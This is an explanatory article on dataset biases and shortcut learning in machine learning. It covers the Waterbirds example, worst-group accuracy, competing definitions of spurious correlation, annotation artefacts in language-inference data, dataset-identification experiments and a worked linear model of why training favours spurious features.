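# Dataset biases that models learn against human judgement, and why they fail when the data change

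## What a learned dataset bias is

A machine-learning model trained on labelled examples learns whatever patterns help it predict the labels. Some of these patterns come from how people gathered or labelled the examples and have little to do with the task as people understand it. Such a pattern is called a *dataset bias*, and a model has learned the bias when its answers depend on it. Researchers have studied the problem under several names, including shortcut learning, spurious correlation and the Clever Hans effect. The last refers to a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic but actually relied on involuntary cues in its trainer's body language (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *The Clever Hans Mirage*).

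*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token that appears on the scan. Because some hospitals see far more pneumonia than others, the classifier could guess reasonably well from the hospital alone, while learning little about lungs.

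### A thousand photographs

Suppose someone wants software that sorts photographs of birds into landbirds and waterbirds, going by the bird, and collects 1,000 examples. (Researchers use a benchmark called Waterbirds that follows the same plan.)

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 475 | 25 |
| Waterbirds | 25 | 475 |

A classifier could ignore the bird and label each photograph by its background, "landbird" for land and "waterbird" for water. It would get 950 photographs right, a score of 95%, but it would score 0% on both the 25 landbirds photographed on water and the 25 waterbirds photographed on land.

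A *feature* is any property of an input that a model can use to predict, whether or not people can name it. The shape of the bird and a pattern of pixels too fine for the eye to notice are both features. A *core feature* is one that people judge should decide the answer, here the bird's own characteristics. A *spurious feature*, such as the background, predicts the label in the training data, but people judge that it should not decide the answer. A *group* is all the examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature, so each cell of the table is a group.

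The 95% is the *average accuracy*, and the 0% is the *worst-group accuracy*, which is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst. They differ so much because the average gives every photograph equal weight, and the two groups where the background is misleading contain only 50 photographs.

Ordinary training has the same indifference to small groups. It goes by the name of *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM): choose the model $f$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples,

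$$L_{\text{avg}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\, L_g(f).$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its label, and $\ell$ a penalty that grows as the prediction gets worse. The second form splits the same sum by group, where $L_g$ is the average loss within group $g$ and $n_g$ is the number of examples in it. The two large groups have a weight of 0.475 each and the two small ones 0.025 each. The worst-group loss is $\max_g L_g(f)$, and the ERM objective has no term for it.

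Put numbers in. Let the penalty be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and compare the background classifier with a rival that looks only at the bird and gets 92% right in every group. The rival's average loss is 0.08 and the background classifier's is 0.05, so ERM prefers the background classifier, whose worst-group accuracy is 0% against the rival's 92%. (Real training uses smoother penalties, and it often favours backgrounds for a further reason, that they can be easier to learn.)

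*Reliance* is how much a model's output changes when one feature changes and the others stay fixed. The direct way to measure it is with a *counterfactual pair*, two inputs made to differ in only one feature. For example, one image might show a duck on a lake and the other the same duck pasted into a forest. The background classifier always gives these two images different answers, but its answer stays the same when a pheasant replaces the duck on the same lake.

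Such pairs take work to make, but existing data can give a first indication. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, uses examples where a cue is present but the correct label is not the one that usually goes with it. It tests whether the model predicts the usual label more often on these examples than when the cue is absent. Among the photographs, these examples are the 25 waterbirds on land. The background classifier labels all 25 as landbirds and never predicts "landbird" when the background is water. This is weaker evidence than a counterfactual pair, since waterbirds on land may also differ from other waterbirds in pose or species. *UNMASK* uses the comparison as a screen before it generates counterfactuals.

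A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on spurious features and works on the training distribution but fails elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues reach this idea by narrowing down all possible rules. Many rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training examples but fail on new examples from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. Shortcuts work on both but fail on systematically different data. The intended solution works on all three.

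Their demonstration uses pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A simple three-layer network learned the location rule. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than chance once location no longer matched category. A held-out test set drawn the same way as the training set could not have revealed that the network relied on location, because all three rules pass it. Likewise, the background classifier would again score about 95% on another 1,000 bird photographs collected the same way.

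### Regularity, reliance and objection

A learned dataset bias involves three facts that people often confuse: the data contain a regularity, the model relies on it, and people object to that reliance. Each needs different evidence. Counting photographs establishes the regularity, but showing that the model relies on it requires testing the trained model. Whether people object depends on what they want the model for.

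In practice, too, one model can rely on a regularity in a dataset while another model trained on the same data does not. Geirhos and colleagues separate the shortcut opportunity in a dataset from the rule a model actually forms, and their stars and moons example shows why. Their network was fully connected, meaning that every unit in a layer takes input from every unit in the layer before, so it could treat each position in the picture differently. A convolutional network could not have learned the location shortcut, because it applies the same small filters everywhere in the picture. A table of correlations in a dataset therefore does not prove that any particular model has learned them.

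A model can also rely on a feature without anyone objecting. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) points out that someone might want to classify birds by habitat, in which case the background is the relevant feature and the bird's appearance is the spurious one. The classifier's reliance on the background would then be correct behaviour instead of a defect, even though the classifier and the 1,000 photographs are unchanged.

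People can also object to a model using a regularity that is real. Online abuse falls heavily on minority groups, so mentions of those groups predict toxic text. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, call this correlation true and stable, but note that a toxicity filter that uses it will penalise innocent mentions of those groups.

### Which changes in the data expose a shortcut

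A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A shortcut still works under many such shifts.

In a *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the label for any given input stays the same. If all four groups come to contain more photographs taken at dusk, the background classifier stays 95% accurate as long as land and water remain distinguishable. In a *label shift*, the frequencies of the labels change but each class looks the same as before. If 900 of the next 1,000 birds are waterbirds, and 95% of each kind are still in their usual habitat, the classifier gets 855 waterbirds and 95 landbirds right, so its accuracy is still 95%.

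A change in the relation between the spurious feature and the label exposes the shortcut. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) describes this relation with one number, $\alpha$, between −1 and 1, in a toy model of restaurant reviews. Praise for pizza and complaints about sushi each make up $(1+\alpha)/4$ of the reviews, while complaints about pizza and praise for sushi each make up $(1-\alpha)/4$. With $\alpha = 0.9$, a thousand reviews divide into groups of 475, 475, 25 and 25, the same split as in the photographs. A classifier that uses only the spurious feature has accuracy $(1+\alpha)/2$, which is 95% at $\alpha = 0.9$, 50% at $\alpha = 0$ and 5% at $\alpha = -0.9$. The classifier that uses the bird is right 92% of the time in every group, so its accuracy stays at 92% throughout.

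The usual categories of shift overlap here. A change in $\alpha$ counts as a covariate shift because the correct label for each whole photograph stays the same; a duck in a forest is still a duck. But the relation between the label and the background alone does change. *Concept shift* is more drastic because the correct label for the same input changes, as it would if zoologists redefined landbirds and waterbirds. Even a model that relies only on core features can fail then, so failure under concept shift is poor evidence that a model uses a shortcut.

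A shortcut can also fail because its feature disappears. If every photograph shows a bird against the same grey studio wall, the background classifier has no information it can use to tell the birds apart.

### The dispute over "spurious"

So far a feature has counted as spurious because people judge that it should not decide the answer. Many papers seek a less subjective definition, and they have proposed several that conflict with one another.

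Some definitions are statistical. An earlier survey, *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), defines a spurious correlation as an association in the training set between a class and an attribute that is "non-predictive" of the class, where the same attribute can occur with more than one class. The bird photographs fit this definition, since land appears behind both kinds of bird. Steinmann and colleagues object that a correlation can be perfect and still spurious, and they seem right. If the 50 mismatched photographs were deleted, the background would predict the label without exception. We would still not want a classifier that relies on the background, and the model would have lost the only examples that could have corrected it. The term "non-predictive" is also a problem, because the attribute does predict the class in the training set, or no model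 would learn it. The term must therefore mean something like "not predictive where it matters", and somebody has to decide where it matters.

Steinmann and colleagues make that decision explicit by giving each task a set of relevant features and calling any correlation between the label and a feature outside that set spurious. They then sort these correlations by origin. *World-induced* correlations also hold outside the dataset. Waterbirds, for example, spend more time on water. *Sampling-induced* correlations arise from the way the data were gathered, as when all the waterbird pictures, and none of the landbird pictures, carry a photographer's signature. A more faithful sample of the world would remove the signature correlation but not the habitat correlation. Strictly, only the signature is a bias of the dataset, though researchers use "dataset bias" for both, and the strength of the habitat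 correlation in a given collection still depends on who photographed what.

On the causal view, a correlation is spurious when the feature has no causal effect on the label. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, defines this using a graph whose arrows stand for direct causal effects. An association between two variables in the data is spurious if no arrow in the graph accounts for it. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses a similar idea, a feature that predicts a concept without being causally necessary for it. The test is to imagine changing the feature and ask whether the label would change too. For example, a duck on a lake would still be a waterbird if the lake were drained, so the lake has no causal effect on the label.

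The causal definition is precise, but it does not match what people object to. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon affects both, and neither affects the other, so their correlation is spurious in the causal sense. But the correlation is likely to stay stable, and someone could use the brightness of the night to predict tides reasonably well.

Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers to find out what researchers mean when they call a correlation spurious. Only 12 papers used a causal definition. Another reason for calling a correlation spurious was that it would not generalise to new data (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), was harmful (80), or would not be used by a human (53), and a paper could count in more than one category. All four of these objections could be made to the X-ray classifier. The counts depend on how Bell and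 Wang interpreted each paper, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the causal definition was clearly rare.

The definitions can give different results for the same sentence. Eisenstein considers *the pizza was amazing*, from a set of reviews by people who like pizza, where both "pizza" and "amazing" are associated with positive reviews. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, hold that in a language-understanding task no single word should carry information about the label, because meaning depends on how words combine. On that definition both words are spurious. On the causal definition only "pizza" is, because replacing it with "movie" leaves the review positive, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. If the test is whether a word still predicts the label in new data, "pizza" fails when the reviewers dislike pizza, and "amazing", though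 much safer, fails under sarcasm or negation. A restaurant that only wants to forecast its own ratings from the same customers might accept both words.

The disagreement also occurs in the other direction. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) construct a training set of four phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the set has no bias by the single-word standard. Yet changing "very" to "not" always reverses the label, so these words are causes of the label that single-word counts would miss. A model could also memorise the four pairs without learning negation, and would then get "not very good" wrong. They conclude that removing every such correlation requires balancing pairs of words as well, then longer combinations, and that balancing all combinations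 up to the length of the longest document leaves nothing to learn.

Eisenstein concludes that defining spuriousness meaningfully requires knowledge of the domain. That seems correct, and it is a reason to keep human judgement explicit in the definition, so that readers can dispute it. But "spurious" then depends on a purpose, and people with different purposes may classify the same feature differently.

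### Two senses of "human preferences"

The phrase "human preferences" can refer to people's judgement of which features a model should use. In this sense, the background classifier goes against human preferences no matter how well it scores.

Judging what ought to count is different from describing how people see. Context influences people too, and Geirhos and colleagues note that people react faster to an object in its expected surroundings. A birdwatcher who spots ducks more quickly on ponds would still say that the pond isn't what makes the bird a duck. Developers also don't always want a system to imitate people. In medicine, they may want one that outperforms doctors, perhaps by using signs that doctors overlook.

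In work on language models, the same phrase usually means a set of recorded comparisons. A person sees two answers to the same request and marks the better one, and many such records make up *preference data*. Developers use this data to train a *reward model*, which scores answers, and then train the language model, called the *policy*, to produce answers that score highly. These preferences are labels, and as with any label, a feature can predict them for bad reasons. If the chosen answers in a collection tend to be longer, length predicts the choice much as water predicts "waterbird", though the people who made the choices might well say that length should not count. A model that learned to favour long answers would then fit their recorded preferences but go against their judgement.

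## How collecting and labelling data creates misleading regularities

People who assemble a dataset rarely intend to pair waterbirds with water. The pairing comes from ordinary decisions: where to get photographs, how to take them, which ones to discard, what to tell the people who label them, and what to do when those people disagree. Any of these can leave behind a feature that predicts the label. (Someone can also plant such a feature on purpose. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives the examples of data poisoning, which is an attack, and watermarking, which marks who owns a model.)

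### Sources and filters

*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (Zeng, Yin and Liu, 2024) compares three image collections that developers use to train general-purpose vision models. YFCC holds 100 million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr. CC holds 12 million captioned images from across the web, and DataComp holds about a billion from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies web pages in bulk. YFCC leans heavily towards outdoor scenes and people doing things together. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to Flickr, whose users often post personal photographs, landscapes and social occasions. CC and DataComp have more logos, adverts and other digital graphics because these are common on web pages.

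Filtering adds further bias. DataComp has the fewest distinct objects per image of the three datasets. Its creators kept images that resemble those in ImageNet, an older labelled dataset, and Zeng and colleagues think this favoured pictures of a single object. The creators also kept images that match their captions according to CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits a picture, and this favours images containing writing. These explanations are plausible, but a firm test would require rebuilding DataComp without the filters. If they are right, a filter passes on the biases of the dataset or model it relies on.

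### Capture conditions and the blank background

The conditions under which someone takes a photograph also leave traces in the image, and people can't always see them. Researchers can look for these traces by cutting a small patch of background, containing no part of the object, from every image and training a classifier on the patches alone. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) describes how Dhar and Shamir (2021) did this with patches of 20 by 20 pixels. On Yale Faces B, a face recognition benchmark, the network identified the right person 87.8% of the time, compared with about 3.6% for guessing. On Kvasir, a set of endoscopy images, it reached 30.75%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

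The Yale patches contain no face or hair. Presumably lighting, camera settings or sensor noise differed slightly from one person's photographs to the next. Erukude and colleagues also describe a 2015 study in which Model and Shamir tried the same test on several object-recognition benchmarks, including COIL-20, a set of objects on a turntable. Every benchmark gave accuracy above chance, and the effect was much stronger where the photographers had worked in controlled conditions. That may seem backwards, since control is supposed to remove distractions. But if a laboratory photographs one object after another with the same equipment, any small drift in the equipment lines up with the label. Photographs from thousands of different cameras are less likely to have such a neat pattern. (The metal token in the hospital X-rays was a visible trace of the same general kind.)

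A *partial-input test* withholds the part of the input that ought to matter. A high score shows that the dataset contains a shortcut, but a network trained on whole images may not use it, because it also has the withheld part to learn from. A low score doesn't rule out a shortcut, since the misleading feature may be on the object itself. Some images, such as scans that fill the frame, have no blank background to cut out. For those, Erukude and colleagues propose applying Fourier transforms, wavelet transforms and median filters to the whole image, because these operations affect the visible content and the background signal differently.

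### Instructions to annotators

A well-known case of the same problem occurs in text datasets for *natural language inference*. In this task, a model receives two sentences, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or definitely false (contradiction). For SNLI, a large dataset for this task, crowd workers were given a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. The hypothesis alone should reveal very little about the correct label, because the label depends on the premise.

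In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on only the hypothesis, represented as a bag of single words and word pairs. It classified 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied genres, it scored 53.9% on text from familiar genres and 52.3% on text from unfamiliar ones, compared with about 35% for guessing. They call the patterns that made this possible *annotation artefacts*, and suggest that workers developed habits that let them write quickly.

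To find the habits, they measured how strongly each word goes with each label, using pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}.$$

Here $p(w,c)$ is the probability of finding word $w$ together with label $c$, and the PMI is zero when the two are independent. They first added 100 to every count so that rare words would not dominate the list. If the three labels are equally common and a word occurs ten times, always in contradictions, its smoothed counts are 110, 100 and 100, and its PMI is only about 0.06. A word that occurs 10,000 times, with 9,000 in contradictions and 500 with each of the other two labels, has a PMI of about 0.97.

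The habits are fairly easy to guess from the words at the top of the list. *Nobody*, *no* and *never* are associated with contradiction, since the quickest way to contradict a sentence is to negate it. *Sleeping* is too, because it rules out almost any activity, as is *cat*, probably because many of the premises describe photographs of dogs. Entailed hypotheses use general words such as *animal* and *instrument* in place of *dog* and *guitar*. Neutral ones add a detail that could be true, often a reason or purpose.

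Hypothesis length also helps predict the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens (roughly, words), while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. Some workers seem to have written entailed hypotheses just by deleting words from the premise, because 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

The instructions probably encouraged some of this. The SNLI guidelines gave workers an example with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." The entailed hypothesis was "There are animals outdoors," and the neutral one described puppies running "to catch a stick." *Animal* and *outdoors* both ended up among the five words most strongly associated with entailment, and purpose clauses became a sign of neutrality. Gururangan and colleagues say the example "likely primed the annotators". The close match supports this,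 but it remains an inference because they did not compare the example with a different one.

They then tested whether ordinary models, which receive both sentences, also benefit from these artefacts. They split each test set into *easy* examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and *hard* ones, which it got wrong. The best of the three models they tried scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part, so the overall score overstated its ability to reason about pairs of sentences. But the hypothesis-only classifier scores zero on the hard part by definition, so the model must have been using the premise as well. Hard examples may also be more difficult for reasons unrelated to artefacts.

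These results are from 2018, but new models can still learn the artefacts in SNLI. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a hypothesis-only model was most confident on contradictions, with an average confidence of 0.84, and its top features for them were *not*, *nobody*, *no* and *never*. Replacing the crowd workers with language models doesn't remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) tested three datasets whose hypotheses were written by language models, and hypothesis-only classifiers did well on them too. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences also transferred better to another model's sentences than to SNLI, so the language models may share artefacts of their own.

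### Combining labels

The last step is to turn several people's answers into one label. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, point out that labellers may use different words for the same thing, such as "grass" and "lawn" or "painting" and "picture". They give this as a probable cause of differences between datasets but did not measure it, so the evidence is weaker than for the other steps.

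Combining several people's labels could strengthen a misleading pattern. Suppose labellers call a patch of green "lawn" 70% of the time when a house is in view and 30% of the time when there is no house. If five people label each picture independently and the majority answer is kept, the final label is "lawn" for about 84% of the pictures with a house and 16% of those without. The gap grows from 40 percentage points in individual answers to about 67 in the dataset, and the final labels omit the disagreement that might have warned someone. A similar thing can happen when developers combine people's comparisons of a language model's answers into preference data.

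### Name That Dataset

Together, these steps give a dataset a recognisable character. Torralba and Efros tested this by taking 1,000 images from each of twelve datasets for recognising objects and scenes, and training a linear classifier to identify which dataset an image came from. If every dataset were a fair sample of the visual world, the classifier would do no better than chance, which is 8%. The best version got 39% of new images right.

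Some of the differences between datasets reflect different aims, since one contained pictures of city streets and another pictures of single objects. To control for this, the test was repeated with only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, and accuracy in identifying the source dataset was 61%, compared with 20% by chance. Caltech-101 had mostly side views, ImageNet had many racing cars, and the cars in LabelMe often had small objects in front of them.

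Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment with far larger collections, whose creators had aimed for variety. They trained a modern convolutional network on a million images each from YFCC, CC and DataComp. The network correctly identified the source of 84.7% of held-out images, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. Across all 20 combinations of three datasets chosen from six, accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%. It was lowest for CC, DataComp and LAION, probably because DataComp and LAION both draw on Common Crawl.

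The network did more than memorise images. When Liu and He split YFCC at random into three pretend datasets, a network could memorise small training sets perfectly but did no better than chance on new images. On the real datasets, twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4% accuracy, even though they could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked. A network with only 7,000 parameters, tiny by modern standards, reached 72.4%.

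To test whether the network was relying on low-level traces, such as those left by file compression, Liu and He trained new networks on images that they had blurred, recoloured, shrunk or covered in noise. Accuracy fell but stayed high. With the stronger blur, for example, it was 78.1%. They concluded that the network used more than low-level traces.

### The resolution objection

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, think that conclusion was premature. The collections contain images of different sizes, and software resizes them all to 224 by 224 pixels before the network receives them. Shrinking a large photograph leaves different traces in the pixels than enlarging a small one, and adding blur or noise may not remove these traces.

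Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three networks to identify which of three image collections, including DataComp and CC, an image came from. The networks were right between 84% and 87% of the time. The researchers then tested them on computer-generated textures that depicted nothing. Of 1,000 textures made at 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, the networks assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp. At 640 by 640, a size typical of CC, they assigned about half to CC. When the researchers shrank all the real images to 112 by 112 and enlarged them again, accuracy fell to between 68% and 72%. When they trained the networks on *residual images*, the difference between an original and a copy that had been shrunk and enlarged again, accuracy rose to 88% or 89%.

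The texture experiment is good evidence that the networks respond to resolution. The other two experiments are harder to interpret because they don't cleanly separate resolution from content. Shrinking an image also destroys real detail, and a residual image keeps mostly fine detail, including the outlines of objects.

Their alternative test does without a classifier trained on dataset names. They passed each image through DINOv2, a vision model whose training pushes it to give similar outputs for different crops and recolourings of the same picture. They compressed the outputs to 20 numbers per image, let a standard algorithm sort the images into three clusters, and matched clusters to datasets in whichever way gave the best score:

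$$\text{Acc} = \max_{\pi} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big(c_i = \pi(\hat{c}_i)\big).$$

Here $c_i$ is the true dataset of image $i$, $\hat{c}_i$ is its cluster, and $\pi$ pairs clusters with datasets. The result was 46.95%, compared with 66.91% for a linear classifier trained on the same DINOv2 outputs with dataset names as labels.

Saleknia and Sabokrou attribute this gap to artefacts, and they have some evidence. They used a super-resolution model to make enlarged copies of DataComp images, so that each original and its copy showed the same content. A linear classifier distinguished originals from copies with 76.61% accuracy, while clustering performed at chance. But a measure of content should detect differences in content as well as ignore artefacts, and clustering detects only differences large enough to shape the main groups. If all three collections contain people, products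 and landscapes in different proportions, the clusters will form around those subjects and miss subtler differences within each. Saleknia and Sabokrou tried every number of clusters from two to ten, and the match with the datasets stayed weak, but even ten clusters are a coarse division of everything people photograph.

Zeng and colleagues had already taken the opposite approach to the question, removing one kind of information at a time and training a new classifier on what was left. Chance accuracy is again 33.3%.

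| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original images | 82.0% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Maps giving the type of object at each pixel | 69.8% |
| One-sentence captions written by a model | 63.8% |
| Named boxes around objects | 61.9% |
| The same pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| One average colour per image | 48.5% |

The captions matter most here because they can't carry the pixel traces of resizing, although one might occasionally mention that a picture is blurry. If captions alone give 63.8%, the collections differ in what they show, and by more than clustering suggests. Saleknia and Sabokrou accept that some difference in content remains, and the themes they found in their clusters (people and interiors in CC, products in DataComp, outdoor views in YFCC) largely agree with Zeng and colleagues' findings. The 84.7% probably reflects both content and traces of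 processing, in proportions that nobody has yet established.

### Harmful bias or different content

Even a perfect score on Name That Dataset would show only that the collections differ, not that they have a harmful bias. DataComp's plain backgrounds, for example, may be an advantage for a shop that wants to recognise its own products.

The difference between datasets does harm when it lines up with a label or when a dataset lacks something the model will need. Suppose a classifier is trained to tell dogs from mugs, with the dogs taken from YFCC and the mugs from DataComp. A white background then predicts "mug", and traces of resizing might too. These traces are trivial as a description of content, but they can still be a serious problem if the model uses them as a shortcut, which is a reason not to dismiss the resolution result as a flaw in the test.

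A more direct check for harm is to train on one dataset and test on another, as Torralba and Efros did with six datasets. When classifiers had to decide whether an image contained a car, their scores (measured by average precision) averaged 53.4% when the training and test images came from the same dataset and 27.5% when they came from different ones. The datasets also differ in difficulty, so some of these comparisons need care. A person classifier trained on ImageNet scored 20.7% on ImageNet and averaged 33.9% on the other five datasets, but only because two easy datasets raised the average, and it scored below 12% on the remaining three.

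Torralba and Efros also examined whether datasets have enough variety in their negative examples, the images without the target object. They tested detectors on each dataset's own cars and people but drew the negative examples from all six datasets. Performance fell by about 20% for three popular datasets, which suggests that the detectors had learned to distinguish cars and people from only a narrow range of other things.

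### More data of the same kind

A larger dataset does get rid of coincidences. In the notation used earlier for restaurant reviews, $\alpha$ measures how closely a spurious feature follows the label, and its estimate from $n$ random examples has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha^2}{n}}.$$

For a feature with no real connection to the label, $\alpha = 0$ and the error falls from 0.1 with 100 examples to 0.01 with 10,000. An accidental pattern in a small sample therefore weakens as the sample grows.

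Collecting more data in the same way doesn't remove a pattern that the collection method created. With 100,000 bird photographs instead of 1,000, $\alpha$ would still be about 0.9, though the estimate would be more precise. Each mismatched group would grow from 25 photographs to about 2,500, which would give more examples to a method designed to use them. But these groups would still make up the same share of the average loss, so ordinary training would give them no more weight than before.

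In the dataset experiments, too, more training images made the source easier to recognise. Torralba and Efros found that accuracy did not level off as they added images, and the accuracy of Liu and He's network rose from 72.4% with 10,000 images per dataset to 84.7% with a million. Saleknia and Sabokrou suggest that the extra images only represented each dataset's resolutions more accurately. That seems unlikely to be the full explanation, because they also report that 2,000 images are enough to match the resolution distribution almost perfectly.

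Deleting the offending examples can create a new artefact. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing the word "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses. They suggest balancing such words across the labels, or changing the instructions so that workers use a wider range of strategies.

Data of a different kind can help more. Liu and He trained models on each of six collections, and on a mixture of the same total size with one sixth of the images from each. They measured each model's loss on a matching task that needs no labels. Averaged over all six collections, the mixture had the lowest loss, 1.871, against 1.912 for the best single collection. But on any one collection, a model trained on that collection alone did better than one trained on the mixture. On YFCC, for instance, the model trained only on YFCC had a loss of 1.761,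 against 1.940 for the mixture.

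## Why training picks up misleading features

A model trained on the 1,000 bird photographs could learn from either the misleading backgrounds or the birds themselves, but training often favours the backgrounds. A linear model with two inputs shows two of the reasons why, and it is simple enough to work through by hand.

### The first step of training

Let the label $y$ be $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird. The core feature is $x_c = b_c\,y$, which always predicts the label correctly, and the scale $b_c$ sets how large its values are. The spurious feature is $x_s = b_s\,a$, where $a$ equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. For the bird photographs, $p = 0.95$, so the correlation, called $\alpha$ in the restaurant example, is $2p-1 = 0.9$.

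The model's output is $f(x) = w_c x_c + w_s x_s$, and it predicts "waterbird" when the output is positive. Training begins with both weights at zero and uses *gradient descent*, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that most reduces the average loss. While the output is zero for every example, each weight moves in proportion to the average product of its feature and the label. That average is $b_c$ for the core feature and $b_s(2p-1)$ for the spurious one. After one step of size $\eta$,

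$$w_c = \eta\, b_c, \qquad w_s = \eta\, b_s(2p-1), \qquad f(x) = \eta\left[\,b_c^2\, y + b_s^2(2p-1)\,a\,\right].$$

The scales appear squared because a large feature first earns a large weight and then multiplies it.

Suppose the core feature has scale 1 and the spurious feature has scale 2, perhaps because the background fills more of the picture than the bird does. In units of $\eta$, the core feature moves the output by 1 and the spurious feature moves it by 3.6. In the 950 photographs where they agree, the output moves 4.6 in the right direction. In the other 50, it moves $3.6 - 1 = 2.6$ in the wrong direction. After one step, the model classifies exactly as the background classifier does, even though the core feature always matches the label. This happens whenever $b_s^2(2p-1) > b_c^2$.

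This model does recover if training continues. With half the squared error as the loss and steps of size 0.01, the matching photographs reach 90% of their target output after about 60 steps, while the mismatched ones are misclassified until about step 295. Average accuracy stays at 95% for that whole period, so a developer who stopped training because accuracy had levelled off would end up with a model that still relies on the shortcut.

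Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove a similar result for very wide neural networks. They use the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK), an approximation in which a network behaves like a linear model whose many features depend only on its random starting weights. If the spurious feature's strength times $2p-1$ exceeds the core feature's strength, then for some period at the start of training the network's expected output is right on every matching example and wrong on every mismatched one. They also trained ResNet50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds and recorded its outputs for landbirds on land. The output from the background alone settled much sooner than the output from the bird alone. (Some correction methods use the resulting gap in loss to guess which examples belong to the small groups.)

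### When unlimited data does not help

So far the core feature has been perfect. Real photographs show birds at a distance, half hidden or out of focus, so suppose now that the core feature is the label plus random noise, $x_c = y + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ has mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The spurious feature is again $+1$ or $-1$, and $r = 2p - 1$ is its correlation with the label. With unlimited data, the weights that minimise the average squared error satisfy

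$$\begin{pmatrix} 1+\sigma^2 & r \\ r & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} w_c \\ w_s \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ r \end{pmatrix},$$

and therefore

$$w_c = \frac{1-r^2}{1+\sigma^2-r^2}, \qquad w_s = \frac{r\,\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2-r^2}.$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $r = 0.9$, the weights are $0.19/1.19 \approx 0.16$ for the core feature and $0.9/1.19 \approx 0.76$ for the spurious one. Changing the background from land to water moves the output by about 1.5, while changing the bird moves it by about 0.3 on average. Training longer or using a larger sample would not change these weights, because they are already the best linear weights for the data.

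The background is useful only because the core feature is noisy. If the noise is Gaussian, the sign of the core feature alone gives the right label about 84% of the time, and the background can settle many of the doubtful cases. When $\sigma^2 = 0$, the core feature predicts the label exactly. Any weight on the background would then only create errors in the mismatched photographs, so the formula gives the spurious feature a weight of zero. At $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, that weight is already 0.31.

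It also matters whether the noise is in the labels or in the core feature. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies linear regression with many inputs, where the label depends on the core feature plus noise and the spurious feature is only correlated with the core one. It measures reliance on the spurious feature by pairing it with an unrelated core feature, like a truck pasted over a boat's blue background, and computing the covariance between the model's output and the original label ("boat"). Without any penalty on the weights, the expected covariance is zero. Noise in the labels averages out, whereas noise in the core feature weakens the model's evidence for each example.

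The model's weights of 0.16 and 0.76 are appropriate for predicting similar data, but people want it to rely on the bird, and it will predict badly if the backgrounds stop matching the birds.

### Simplicity bias

Neural networks can compute far more complicated functions than linear models, but ordinary training tends to find simple rules. This tendency, called *simplicity bias*, is another reason a network can rely on the wrong feature when the core feature needs a more complicated rule. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of telling white swans from bears. A very simple rule based on colour fails only for polar bears. Shape distinguishes the animals almost perfectly, but using it requires a complicated rule.

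Researchers had often praised this tendency to learn simple rules, since such rules tend to carry over to new examples from the same source, but they had left "simple" vague. Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature. The boundary needs one piece if negative values always mean one class and positive values the other, and four if the classes alternate in five bands along the feature.

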